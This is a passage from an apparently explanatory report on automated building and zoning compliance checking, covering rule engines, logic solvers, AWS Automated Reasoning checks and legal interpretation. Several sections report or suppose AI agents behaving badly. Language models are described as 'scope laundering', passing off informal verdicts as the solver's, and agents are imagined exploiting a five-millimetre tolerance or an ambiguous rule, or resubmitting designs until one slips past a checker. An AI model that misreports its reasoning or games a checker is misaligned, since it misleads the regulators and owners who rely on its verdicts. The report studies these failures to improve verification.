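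GPT-5.5's scores on the ten requirements imply that its programs disagreed with the experts only four times. Three parts had a wrong or missing verdict, and one had a verdict although the experts had not labeled it. For a gate, approving a bay that is too narrow is worse than sending a compliant bay to a person, which only wastes some time, but the accuracy score counts both errors the same.

It is also unclear which version of each program the scores describe. The agents rewrite a program many times, and the software scores every version on both the development model and the test model. According to the paper's pseudocode, the researchers keep the test scores only for later analysis, and the final program is the last one written. The results section, however, reports "the best-scoring checkpoint" without specifying which model it scored best on. Another formula in the paper defines the final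 program as the one most accurate on the test model. If Anand and colleagues followed that formula, the test scores helped to select the program and the reported accuracy is too high.

The agents never had access to the test model, so they could not have tailored their code to it, but the best version's score may still be partly luck. Suppose ten versions of a program each have a 90% chance of judging any given part correctly, and the test has 27 parts, as the parking-bay test does. A typical version gets about 24 right. If the errors are independent, there is a 93% chance that the best of the ten gets at least 26. The effect is smaller for real versions, because they share most of their code. It would still favour ARCHER over the single agent, which probably produced fewer versions. Selecting the best version is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.47 to 0.85, but it could account for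 a few hundredths, which is about the gap between the two best models. Publishing the scores of the last versions would settle the question.

### How wide is a parking bay?

Anand and colleagues show that even a clear rule can leave open how to measure. Their example requires parking bays to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. An architect might model a bay as a solid shape, as painted lines or as an object with its width and length typed in. A program could read only the typed-in values, or read them and measure the shape if they are missing. It could also ignore them and measure either the bay's outline on the plan or the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The table shows which methods work.

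| The bay in the building model | Typed-in values only | Typed-in values, or the shape if they are missing | Outline on the plan | Smallest enclosing rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, with correct values | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Values out of date | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Painted lines that enclose no area | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Skewed or not rectangular | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
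| A column stands partly in the bay | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

None of the four methods works for every bay, and none accounts for a column standing inside one. If a column takes up 20 centimetres of a 2.5-metre bay, the driver has only 2.3 metres, but all four methods could return 2.5 metres and pass the bay.

Floor area has the same problem. If the invented house has walls six inches thick, its floor area is 3,040 square feet measured to their outer faces, which breaks the limit, but 2,886 measured to their inner faces, which meets it. A good ordinance specifies which measure to use, but someone still has to notice the definition and code it.

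Anand and colleagues object to solving this by writing more precise rules, because a precise rule for parking bays would need terms such as "minimum-area bounding box". The experts who understand the rule's purpose often can't assess such terms, and the programmers who understand them may not know what the rule is for.

They also argue that any fixed geometric procedure is correct only for some building models. A program combines a limited number of operations, such as measuring distances and testing whether shapes overlap. But architects can model the same physical space in an unlimited number of ways, and the regulator usually cares about a practical matter, such as whether a person can get through. Programmers can add code for more cases. Solibri's parking template, for instance, can single out bays with particular obstructions nearby. By their argument, though, each addition would still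 leave some models that the program can't handle.

The argument is not a mathematical proof, because a finite program can be right about infinitely many cases, as a program that adds whole numbers is. But it is convincing as a description of real building models. A checker can still be sound without handling every model, as long as it detects the ones it can't handle and does not approve them, which is the purpose of ALERT and MANUAL_CHECK. Authorities can also make the task easier by requiring architects to model buildings in a standard way. BUILD UP reports that a Finnish project has defined how designers should classify the parts of a building so that checks can run without manual input.

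Recognising the difficult cases is hard too, as the one complete program in the ARCHER paper shows. This program of nearly 400 lines checks that motorcycle bays are at least 1.2 metres wide and 2.5 metres long. It returns ALERT in many doubtful situations, such as when it can't identify a single space that contains the bay. But it measures the smallest rectangle around the bay and doesn't check for columns, so it can pass an obstructed bay. It also measures on the flat plan, so it would underestimate the length of a sloping bay.

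The program also allows a tolerance of five millimetres, so a bay 1.196 metres wide passes. This may be reasonable, since building models often contain small rounding errors. But it changes the rule, in one line of code that experts on the rule may not be able to read. An agent trying to fit as many bays as possible into a car park would soon make every bay five millimetres too narrow.

### Errors in the facts

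Many applicants have only drawings and no building model. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would convert images of apartment plans into structured data and check that data against coded versions of Australian design standards. The system is still mostly a concept, with some initial experiments, but the paper usefully describes what can go wrong when software reads a drawing.

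The software converts pixels into metres using the page size, the image resolution and the scale printed on the drawing. A small error in this conversion can change the verdict. If a scanner shrinks the plan of the invented house by 1%, its measured area falls by about 2%, from 3,040 square feet to 2,980. The oversized house then passes if the engine takes the lot's area from the land records.

Other facts depend on symbols and labels. To check rules about sunlight, the software has to work out the building's orientation from the north arrow, which architects draw in many styles. If a plan has no room labels, the software must infer each room's purpose from objects such as a bed or a sink. Plans of large apartment buildings are harder to read because they can show 10 to 15 apartments on a floor, and the software must find the boundaries between them. Gautam and colleagues cite tests in which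 existing methods did much worse on such plans than on plans of single apartments.

Gautam and colleagues also consider models that take both images and text as input. These models can describe a plan plausibly, but the researchers judge them not yet reliable enough to use alone for detailed geometric checks. Newer models may soon do better. Manual measurement can also be unreliable. In an earlier Australian study, trained assistants extracted the data for 122 design measures from the plans of 172 apartment buildings, and Gautam and colleagues list human error and inconsistency among the limitations.

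Errors can even arise when the agent passes facts to the engine. The agent that Wan and colleagues built converts square metres into square feet before it calls COMcheck, but the energy standard has separate metric and American editions whose thresholds are not exactly equivalent. One threshold is 2,300 square metres in the metric edition and 25,000 square feet (about 2,323 square metres) in the American edition. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the metric threshold but below the American one, even if the agent converts its area correctly.

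### Errors in translating the rules

In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied how well a language model can translate regulations into code. They trained a small model on 664 examples from Singapore's codes of practice. Each example paired a regulation with an outline of a working program that checks it. The outline shows the program's functions and classes (its named building blocks) and how they fit together, but leaves out the calculations.

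After ordinary training, the model's outlines for 68 test regulations contained an average of 21.6 functions and classes that were not in the correct outline. Further training with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model for outlines that resembled the correct ones, reduced the average only to 18.6.

These numbers probably overstate the errors, because a function counts as invented if it has a different name. In one case the model wrote "CheckRuleWidth" where the correct outline had "GetLinkwayWidth", and the researchers acknowledge that the two have the same purpose. Experts also structure such rules differently. In a related study, they were about 0.63 apart on a scale where 0 means identical names and 1 means no overlap. On the same scale, the trained model's outlines were 0.71 from the correct ones, and those of general models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2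 were around 0.9 or more. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that a general model has misunderstood a regulation.

A small distance is equally weak evidence that a model has understood a rule. Even if the outline matches perfectly, the finished program can contain the wrong height limit, because the reward did not depend on whether the code gave correct verdicts. Shi and colleagues suggest that future researchers run the finished programs on test buildings, much as ARCHER does.

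Running the code is a much better test, but it reveals only mistakes that affect a labeled case. If no bay in the development model has a column in it, a program that ignores columns will match every label. The experts who write the rule interpretation also provide the labels, so if they misread the regulation, the agents will code the misreading and the code will still pass the tests.

### Which premises an engine can secure

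The gate can fully secure one of the five premises behind a conditional guarantee, that the version issued is the version checked, if nobody can bypass it. It checks every edit and releases only the file that passed.

Whether the checker is sound depends on the rule. Because an engine is consistent, engineers can reproduce a mistake, correct it and confirm that the correction works. But an engine also applies any leniency in its code consistently, such as the five-millimetre tolerance in the program for motorcycle bays. When a rule only compares two numbers, a programmer can tell from the code whether it could ever approve a violation. A program that searches for escape routes is too complicated to check by reading the code, and testing it on examples can't rule out a false approval either. Ruling one out would take a proof that covers all possible designs.

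An engine can do less to ensure that the facts are true. It can detect that a height is missing or that it differs between the architect's and the engineer's models. If both models give the same wrong height, the engine has nothing to check it against, so a surveyor or an inspector has to measure the actual height.

The remaining premises about the law are that the check includes the current version of every applicable rule and that the code for each rule has the right meaning. An engine can list the rules it applied, with their dates, which makes it much easier for a reviewer to notice a missing rule. But the list will not include an overlay district that nobody entered. An engine also cannot detect that its code misstates a rule. If COMcheck's programmers had used the table in the appendix, the software would have returned the wrong wattage for the bank every time.

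## Formal verification with logic solvers

A rule engine tests only the designs it receives, while a logic solver can also answer questions about all possible designs at once. For example, it can determine whether a house that meets the setback rules could still cover too much of its lot. Its answers can be exact, but they apply to formulas that a person or a language model must first write.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are the kind suited to zoning rules. The "theories" are background rules, such as those of arithmetic, that any answer must respect. The user supplies a set of conditions, and the solver searches for values that make them all true. It returns "sat" with an example if it finds such values, and "unsat" if it proves that none exist. For the conditions "width is over 40" and "width is under 50", it might return "sat" with a width of 45. A solver can also run out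 of time or return "unknown", in which case a gate should hold the design. Programmers usually write the conditions in SMT-LIB, a standard language that lets them send the same problem to different solvers, as *Partial Automation of Verification Condition Proving for Reflex Programs (Draft)* (2026) explains.

### The example lot in logic

To encode the invented lot, a programmer names the quantities that can vary and writes each numerical rule as a condition on them.

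| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| The lot is 50 feet wide | left + width + right = 50 |
| The lot is 100 feet deep | front + depth + rear = 100 |
| Height is at most 30 feet | height ≤ 30 |
| Floor area is at most 0.6 of the lot's area | storeys × width × depth ≤ 0.6 × 5,000 |
| Front and rear setbacks are at least 20 feet each | front ≥ 20 and rear ≥ 20 |
| Side setbacks are at least 5 feet each | left ≥ 5 and right ≥ 5 |
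| (Not in the ordinance) | storeys is a whole number, at least 1; width, depth and height are above 0 |

The last row requires a house to have at least one storey, which is too obvious to write into an ordinance. Without that row, the solver could offer a house with zero storeys, which meets the floor area rule at any width.

To check the original house, the programmer adds its dimensions and the condition that the house breaks at least one rule. The solver returns "sat" because the floor area is 40 square feet over the limit. For the trimmed house, which is 37.5 feet wide with 6.25 feet on each side, it returns "unsat", which means the house breaks none of the rules in the table.

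When a fact is missing, it is unsafe to test whether the house and the rules can all hold together and approve the house if the result is "sat". If the drawing gives no height, the solver can assign 25 feet and return "sat", even though the real house may be 35 feet tall. If the solver searches for a violation instead, it can assign 35 feet, which breaks the rules, so the house does not pass.

Searching for a violation can miss one, because the solver also returns "unsat" when the facts contradict one another. Suppose an agent proposes a 45-foot-wide house on a 50-foot-wide lot and enters six feet for each side setback. The house and setbacks add up to 57 feet, so the facts can't all be true, and the solver returns "unsat" even though the house doesn't fit with those setbacks. The software should therefore confirm that the facts are consistent before it searches for a violation.

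A solver is more useful when some dimensions are undecided, because a rule engine gives the same result with less effort when they are all known.

### Questions about every design

Suppose the town is considering a new rule that a building may cover at most half its lot, and half of this lot is 2,500 square feet. To check whether a house could meet all the existing rules and still break this one, the programmer leaves the house's dimensions open and adds the condition that width × depth is more than 2,500. The solver returns "unsat", meaning no such house is possible, because the setbacks leave a space of only 40 by 60 feet, or 2,400 square feet.

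If the new limit were 40% of the lot, or 2,000 square feet, the solver would return "sat" with an example, such as a one-storey house 40 feet wide and 60 feet deep. A rule engine without the new rule would wrongly approve that house. An engineer could also look for such cases by running the engine on thousands of designs, but no number of tests could prove that none exist under the 50% limit.

The proof applies to this lot but not to larger ones. On a lot 100 feet wide and 200 feet deep, for example, a one-storey house of 80 by 150 feet meets the other rules but covers 60% of the lot. The proof is also limited to rectangular houses whose storeys are all the same size, because the variables can't describe any others. Finally, it assumes that the formulas match the ordinance.

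A solver can also find rules that conflict. Suppose the council raises the front setback to 50 feet and requires houses to be at least 35 feet deep. With the rear setback of 20 feet, a house would need a lot 105 feet deep, but this one is 100. Any two of the three rules can hold together, so someone who compared them in pairs would miss the conflict. A rule engine would reject every design it checked without establishing that no lawful one exists. The solver returns "unsat" and can list a small set of conditions that can't all hold, known as an unsat core. Here the core would contain the three rules and the depth of the lot. A planning agent could then report that no lawful house fits on the lot.

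Some solvers can also find the smallest change that would make a failing case lawful. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, used the solver Z3 this way on 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. A language model translated the law and the facts of each case into conditions. The solver then kept the law fixed and changed as few facts as possible. In one case, it found that an insurance company with too little capital could comply by carrying out an improvement plan it had submitted but not carried out.

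That remedy looks incomplete because, under the formulas for this case, a company with so little capital must also remove a person and obtain approval for its assets. The case facts include neither step, so the solver could treat both as done, as in the missing-height problem.

The programmer also has to specify which facts the solver may change. If the lot's dimensions aren't marked as fixed, the solver's correction for the oversized house could be to make the lot 67 square feet bigger instead of making the house six inches narrower.

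Hsia and colleagues report that the language model's code was correct on the first attempt in 86.2% of cases. They also report that the solver restored compliance with 100% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a language model alone. But they used the solver's own results as the correct answers, so its score was guaranteed to be 100%. The 86.2% figure is more informative because it measures the language model's translation into code.

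### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The best-documented commercial system of this kind checks chatbot answers instead of buildings. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells it as Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

First, the software splits a company's written policy into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

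People can then vet the result if they choose. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in structured English that comes from fixed templates, so that no language model can introduce new errors. They can also write test questions with known answers, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default all three must agree. It then tests the agreed version against the policy's rules and gives one of several verdicts. The invented examples here apply those verdicts to the example lot.

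| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts guarantee the conclusion | "A 28-foot house meets the height limit" |
| Invalid | The rules and the stated facts rule the conclusion out | "A 32-foot house meets the height limit" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "A house of 2,900 square feet meets every numerical rule" |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules | "This lawful 35-foot house needs no further checks" |
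| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | "The house is 30 feet from the road" |
| No translation | The coded rules have no terms for the claim | "The house suits the street" |

Only "Valid" counts as approval. This is the strict form of the check, in which a missing fact prevents approval.

An example about park admission shows what the solver can add. Entry costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. A visitor can pay up to half the price with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar, but using any credit reduces the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. Asked whether a senior with $35.40 can visit in the low season, a chatbot answers no, because the total without credit is $35.75. The solver found a cheaper way using credit. The smaller discount raises the price before tax to $38.13, but the senior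 can cover $15 of that with credit that costs $9, which brings the total after tax to just under $35.34. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had wrongly judged the chatbot's answer to be valid.

### What 99.4% "soundness" means

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, running each pair three times for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had vetted the translated policies. The system approved 179 answers, 10 of which were wrong.

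They report this as 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals (10 of 1,689, or 0.6%). The same ten errors make up 5.6% of the 179 approvals, or about one in 18. The two figures differ so much because the system approved only about a tenth of the answers. Soundness would have been 100% if the system had approved nothing, and about 97.2% if it had approved half the answers with the same error rate among approvals.

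This use of the word also differs from its use in "sound checker", which means a checker that never approves a proposal that breaks the rules as coded. Even if Z3 is sound in that sense, the whole system could still approve wrong answers because the formulas could be wrong.

An and colleagues say they chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any given request is to lead to a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall for valid answers. The system recognised 169 of 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%.

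The choice is reasonable for a company that counts its errors per thousand conversations. It suits a building department much less well, because someone may pour a foundation based on any approval, and the owner needs to know how often approvals are wrong. Soundness also depends on what people submit. The system wrongly approved 1.8% of the answers it should have refused, so if people had submitted only such answers, the same software would have had a soundness of 98.2%.

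The comparison with other methods on the same test is less flattering than the headline figure.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong | Valid answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
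| LINC, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. With only one translation, the solver-based system did no better than language models voting without a solver. LINC made one wrong approval but gave no verdict in 696 cases. Small differences in the number of wrong approvals may not mean much because the three runs of each pair are not independent. The ten errors, for example, could come from as few as four pairs.

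AWS's marketing is harder to defend. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Most readers would take this to mean that the system recognises 99% of correct answers, but it recognised 14.9% on this benchmark. AWS doesn't say in the announcement how it measured the 99%. It also promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow defined rules. Such a guarantee can cover the solver's verdict on the formulas, but not the language models' work in writing them.

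An and colleagues argue that low recall is tolerable because a chatbot can revise an answer that fails. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. A planning agent could use the same kind of feedback to repair its designs. But the system that gave the feedback also judged the revised answers, so the 46% may include new wrong approvals. Each new attempt could be wrongly approved because of a translation error, much as repeated attempts can get an unlawful design past a classifier.

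### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The ten wrong approvals came from policies that nobody had vetted, so careful vetting might prevent such errors. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. They wrote 62 test cases and compared the automatic translation with one that a person had revised.

| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Valid answers not approved | Other answers correctly refused |
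|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 33 | 16 |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 | 24 | 18 |

Vetting removed both wrong approvals and nearly doubled the number of correct ones. It took several hours and uncovered the kind of faults that zoning codes are likely to produce too. The airline's document first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The language model had coded the general rule without the exceptions, so the two rules contradicted each other for a passenger denied boarding. The solver returned "Impossible" and identified both rules. A zoning code that limits height in one section and exempts elevator bulkheads in another could lead to the same error.

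Other faults were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. No solver can settle that, so somebody who knows what the airline intended has to decide, and the decision is then written into the formula.

The study found no wrong approvals in 62 tests, but a wrong approval was possible only in the 18 cases that the system should have refused. With no errors in those 18 cases, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the false-approval rate, even if all the cases were independent. Only about a third of the 62 tests were held out. The person revising the rules could have used the others to find mistakes, so those results are weaker evidence of how the system would handle new questions. If about six of the 18 cases were held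 out, the bound from those six alone would be about 39%. The study shows that vetting helps, but it is far too small to show that a vetted policy is safe.

### Verdicts from a model that did not run the solver

If translation is the weak step, the language model could also read the formulas and give the verdict, since it may notice what they leave out. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each of the 610 examples pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

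Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logical formulas. In one condition, the solver Z3 produced the verdict from these formulas. In another, the same language model was given the formulas and prompted to reach its verdict by running the solver. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 83.0% when it reasoned over the formulas itself, 74.5% when Z3 produced the verdict, and 63.1% when it used only the annotation guidelines, without formulas.

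Writing the formulas evidently helped, but evaluating them with a solver seems to have hurt. The solver, Z3, worked out exactly what the formulas implied, so its mistakes came from the formulas or the code that expressed them. The language model could do better by departing from the formulas. If they omitted an obvious link between two terms, the model could supply the link from its knowledge of contracts, while Z3 had to return "neutral".

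Wang and colleagues found that all five models often reported verdicts that Z3 did not reach when it ran on the same formulas. In what they call "scope laundering," a model reasons informally and presents its verdict as if it came from formal reasoning. The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when cases with invalid code are excluded. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do this less.

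A planning agent could do the same, so the software around it should run the solver itself and take the result from the solver's output, never from the agent's text.

The most dangerous error for a gate is labeling a neutral statement as entailed, and how often Z3 does this matters more than its lower overall accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 made this error in 8.9% of cases when it gave the verdict itself, compared with 3.9% for Z3. The other four models showed the same pattern, except for GPT-OSS. The Sonnet figures need some caution because the published breakdown of Z3's errors adds up to only 12% of cases, while its accuracy implies an error rate of 25.5%.

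### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Many of the disagreements in *Know Your Limits* came from assumptions that lawyers make without noticing. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most lawyers would conclude that confidential information may include something a person said aloud, but in strict logic this doesn't follow without the added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled existing examples by this standard, 71 changed from "entailment" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradiction" to "neutral". Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, so even people who know logic often can't tell whether a clause is complete.

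The solver's strictness is useful because it exposes unstated assumptions. If a zoning rule permits "residential" use and the proposal is for a "house", the solver can't establish compliance until someone adds that a house is a residential use. For a care home or a short-term rental, whether to add that assumption may be the whole legal question. Wang and colleagues suggest having solvers find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a verdict, which a lawyer could then accept or reject. A planner could review these assumptions much faster than the full set of formulas.

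A translator can also add assumptions that the text doesn't support. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request contained permissions and continuing obligations that weren't in the original. When a solver is used to approve or block plans, an invented assumption can be worse than a missing one. Without the line about houses, the solver withholds approval, but if the translator invents a line saying that porches don't count towards floor area, the solver can approve a house that is too big.

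### Welfare notices in California

A study of public benefits shows how a wrong or incomplete formula can go unnoticed in a system with high test scores. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examines CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends benefits, it has to send the applicant a written reason. OpenAI's o1 model translated the eligibility rules and the county's reasons into logic, and an SMT solver then tested whether the reason and the decision were consistent with the rules.

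The evaluation used 50 real cases and 50 more made by reversing the decision but keeping the stated reason. The reported overall accuracy was 97.7%. The reversed cases are easy, however. A notice that grants benefits because the applicant's income is too high contradicts itself, and a solver with a roughly correct rule will detect that. The system was worse at identifying the provision at issue. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for income rules to 0.83 for citizenship rules.

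In the worked example, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income of $2,678.41 a month was above the limit for a household of one. The county used a limit of $1,354, while the researchers' formulas used $2,082, which applies to households with a special status. His income exceeded both limits, so the verdict was the same. For someone earning $1,700 a month, the two limits would give opposite results, and the right one would depend on that person's status. A test that included only incomes above both limits would not reveal the difference.

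Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also count a notice as acceptable if it is merely consistent with the rules. That suits their purpose of finding reasons that can't be legally valid. The same test would be too weak for a zoning gate, because it would pass a drawing that gives no height.

### Checking the translation itself

The two income limits are an example of a common kind of error, in which the formula is wrong but gives the right verdict on the test case. Suppose a translator writes the example lot's side setback rule as "left ≥ 5 or right ≥ 5" instead of "left ≥ 5 and right ≥ 5". The invented house has at least six feet on each side, so it passes under both versions. But the wrong version would also pass a house that touches the neighbour's boundary, as long as the other side had at least five feet.

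In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 950 language-model translations of 197 problems. In 260 of them, or 27%, the solver gave the expected verdict although the formula was not equivalent to the reference version. In one example, the only difference was a "less than" sign in place of "greater than". Some of the 260 may be defensible readings of the problem, but no one can tell those from plain mistakes by the solver's verdict alone.

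A solver can compare a coded rule with a trusted reference by searching for a case that satisfies one but not the other. For the setback rule, it would find a house with no space on the left and 12 feet on the right. But a city coding its ordinance for the first time has no such reference, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a language model's translation of rules into logic. The model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. If the formulas differ, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. But both formulas may be wrong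 even if they match, and the paper describes agreement as "necessary but not sufficient". The check would probably miss the setback error, because the formula with "or" would become "at least five feet on one side", which would become the formula with "or" again.

Singh and colleagues compared several ways to tell right translations from wrong ones, measuring how often each method gave the right translation in a pair the higher score. The solver's verdict alone did no better than chance, because it was the same for both translations. Agreement among five translations succeeded about 86% of the time, and a language model they trained for the task succeeded about 96% of the time. On a smaller set, the round trip succeeded only about 58% of the time. Singh and colleagues were testing their own model against other methods, so others should repeat the comparison. Even at 96%, the model's score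 is a statistical judgement about the formula, so the process still relies on a statistical classifier before the exact solver.

### Newer models make fewer translation errors

Translation is improving quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the valid translations that failed this test were wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better with a single attempt at each statement. A further review classified only four of these two models' 54 failures on the test of meaning as real errors.

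Researchers are also applying this approach to law. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used models to translate American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. GPT-6 got 66% of tax returns right when it calculated them directly with access to web search. A program it wrote from the forms got 95% right on the first attempt. After repairs based on sample returns, the program got every return right in a separate test set.

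That test set has 51 returns, so by the 3/n rule the result supports an error rate below about 6%. The returns also covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers, so an error in one of the other branches could not have affected the score.

Han and colleagues therefore went beyond testing and had an AI agent try to prove that each of 50 sampled calculations coded by Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same result as a reference version for every possible input. The agent succeeded for 43 and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two versions differed. Six of these differences came from errors by Opus 5.5. In one, the program looked up the spouse's date of birth under a label that lacked a colon, found nothing and carried on, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. The seventh came from an error in the reference, which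 gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

Tax forms are easier to translate than most law because the tax authority has already turned the statute into numbered steps for ordinary people. Han and colleagues chose the forms partly for that reason. A zoning ordinance is closer to the statute, with its definitions in one chapter and its exceptions in another. Repeating their equivalence test would also require a reference version, which most towns don't have.

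A planning agent's designs need less translation than the chatbot answers that Amazon's tool checks. Language models must translate every chatbot answer into logic before the solver can start, whereas a building design already consists of numbers. Only the ordinance needs translating, so a city can vet that one translation carefully. But a single mistake in it affects every proposal. If the translation uses "or" where the ordinance requires "and", the solver will correctly prove that a wall on the neighbour's boundary breaks none of the translated rules, even though it violates the ordinance.

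## Rules that need interpretation or official discretion

On some questions, a zoning ordinance has no definite answer until an official or a court chooses one. Until then, a checker can't determine whether a house complies, however good its logic. If it reports "compliant" anyway, the result depends on a choice that its programmers had no authority to make. This problem differs from an error in translating the ordinance into code, such as writing "or" where a setback rule has "and", because in that case the ordinance already has an answer and the code gives a different one.

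### Open texture

The standard example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule forbidding people to take a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart explains that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases", which resemble the standard case in some ways but not others. Logic can't settle these cases, because someone has to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle, and take responsibility for that decision, before logic can show what follows from it.

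Hart later called this feature of rules open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that better drafting can reduce it but never remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether to accept some noise so that children can drive electric toy cars there. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to choose, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

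Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, argued that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose may not be to keep out memorials. Similar cases arise in zoning, such as a flagpole that rises above the height limit. Codes deal with many of the familiar ones through written exceptions, so Fuller's objection seems less troubling for a height limit than for a word like "vehicle".

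The ordinance for the invented lot also needs interpretation, because it caps the floor area ratio at 0.6 without specifying whether a stairwell counts as floor area. Suppose the stairs in the original house, which is 38 feet wide, rise through a 5-by-12-foot opening in the upper floor. An architect and a planner could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to count those 60 square feet. The architect could argue that they aren't floor because nobody can stand on them, and the planner could reply that the opening is still part of the storey. If the stairwell counts, the house has 3,040 square feet and a ratio of 0.608, so it fails. If it doesn't, the house has 2,980 square feet and a ratio of 0.596, so it complies.

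A rule engine can't decide which reading applies, but it can check a design exactly under both. The trimmed house passes under both readings, and a house 39 feet wide fails under both. For houses 40 feet deep with the same stairwell, the verdict depends on the reading only if the width is above 37.5 feet and no more than 38.25, a range of nine inches. The ambiguity therefore probably won't affect most owners, but an agent that adopts the generous reading and designs the largest permitted house will always choose a width in that range.

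*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes s(LAW), a legal programming language that produces several answers to a question, depending on how an official resolves the relevant ambiguities.

This approach doesn't work for "compatible in scale with adjoining houses", because there is no short list of readings to try. Hart discussed a similar standard, a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Some rates are plainly too high or too low, but Hart denied that there is a single correct rate between those extremes. The authority has to reach a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Likewise, the 28-foot house is plainly compatible with neighbours of 27 and 29 feet, and most officials would probably object to it between two 12-foot cottages. If the neighbours are 20 feet high, reasonable officials could disagree.

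A programmer could replace the standard with a number, such as a limit of 25% above the average height of the two adjoining houses. If one is a 16-foot bungalow and the other is 32 feet high, the average is 24 feet and the limit is 30. The 28-foot house would then pass, although it is 75% taller than the bungalow. Hart objected that fixing a meaning like this settles future cases in advance "but also in the dark". A council might still prefer the number because owners could predict the result. But the council would have to adopt it, since replacing the standard with a number in effect amends the ordinance.

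### What programmers can code after a decision

Vague wording is one of several reasons a checker may be unable to give an answer. The table sorts the main difficulties by who can settle them and what programmers can code afterwards. The examples are invented.

| Difficulty | Example on the lot | Who settles it | What programmers can then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Whether a stairwell counts as floor area | The planning department, subject to appeal | The chosen definition, for all later houses |
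| Discretionary standard | Whether the house is "compatible in scale" | An official or board, house by house | The decision on this house, but not on the next one |
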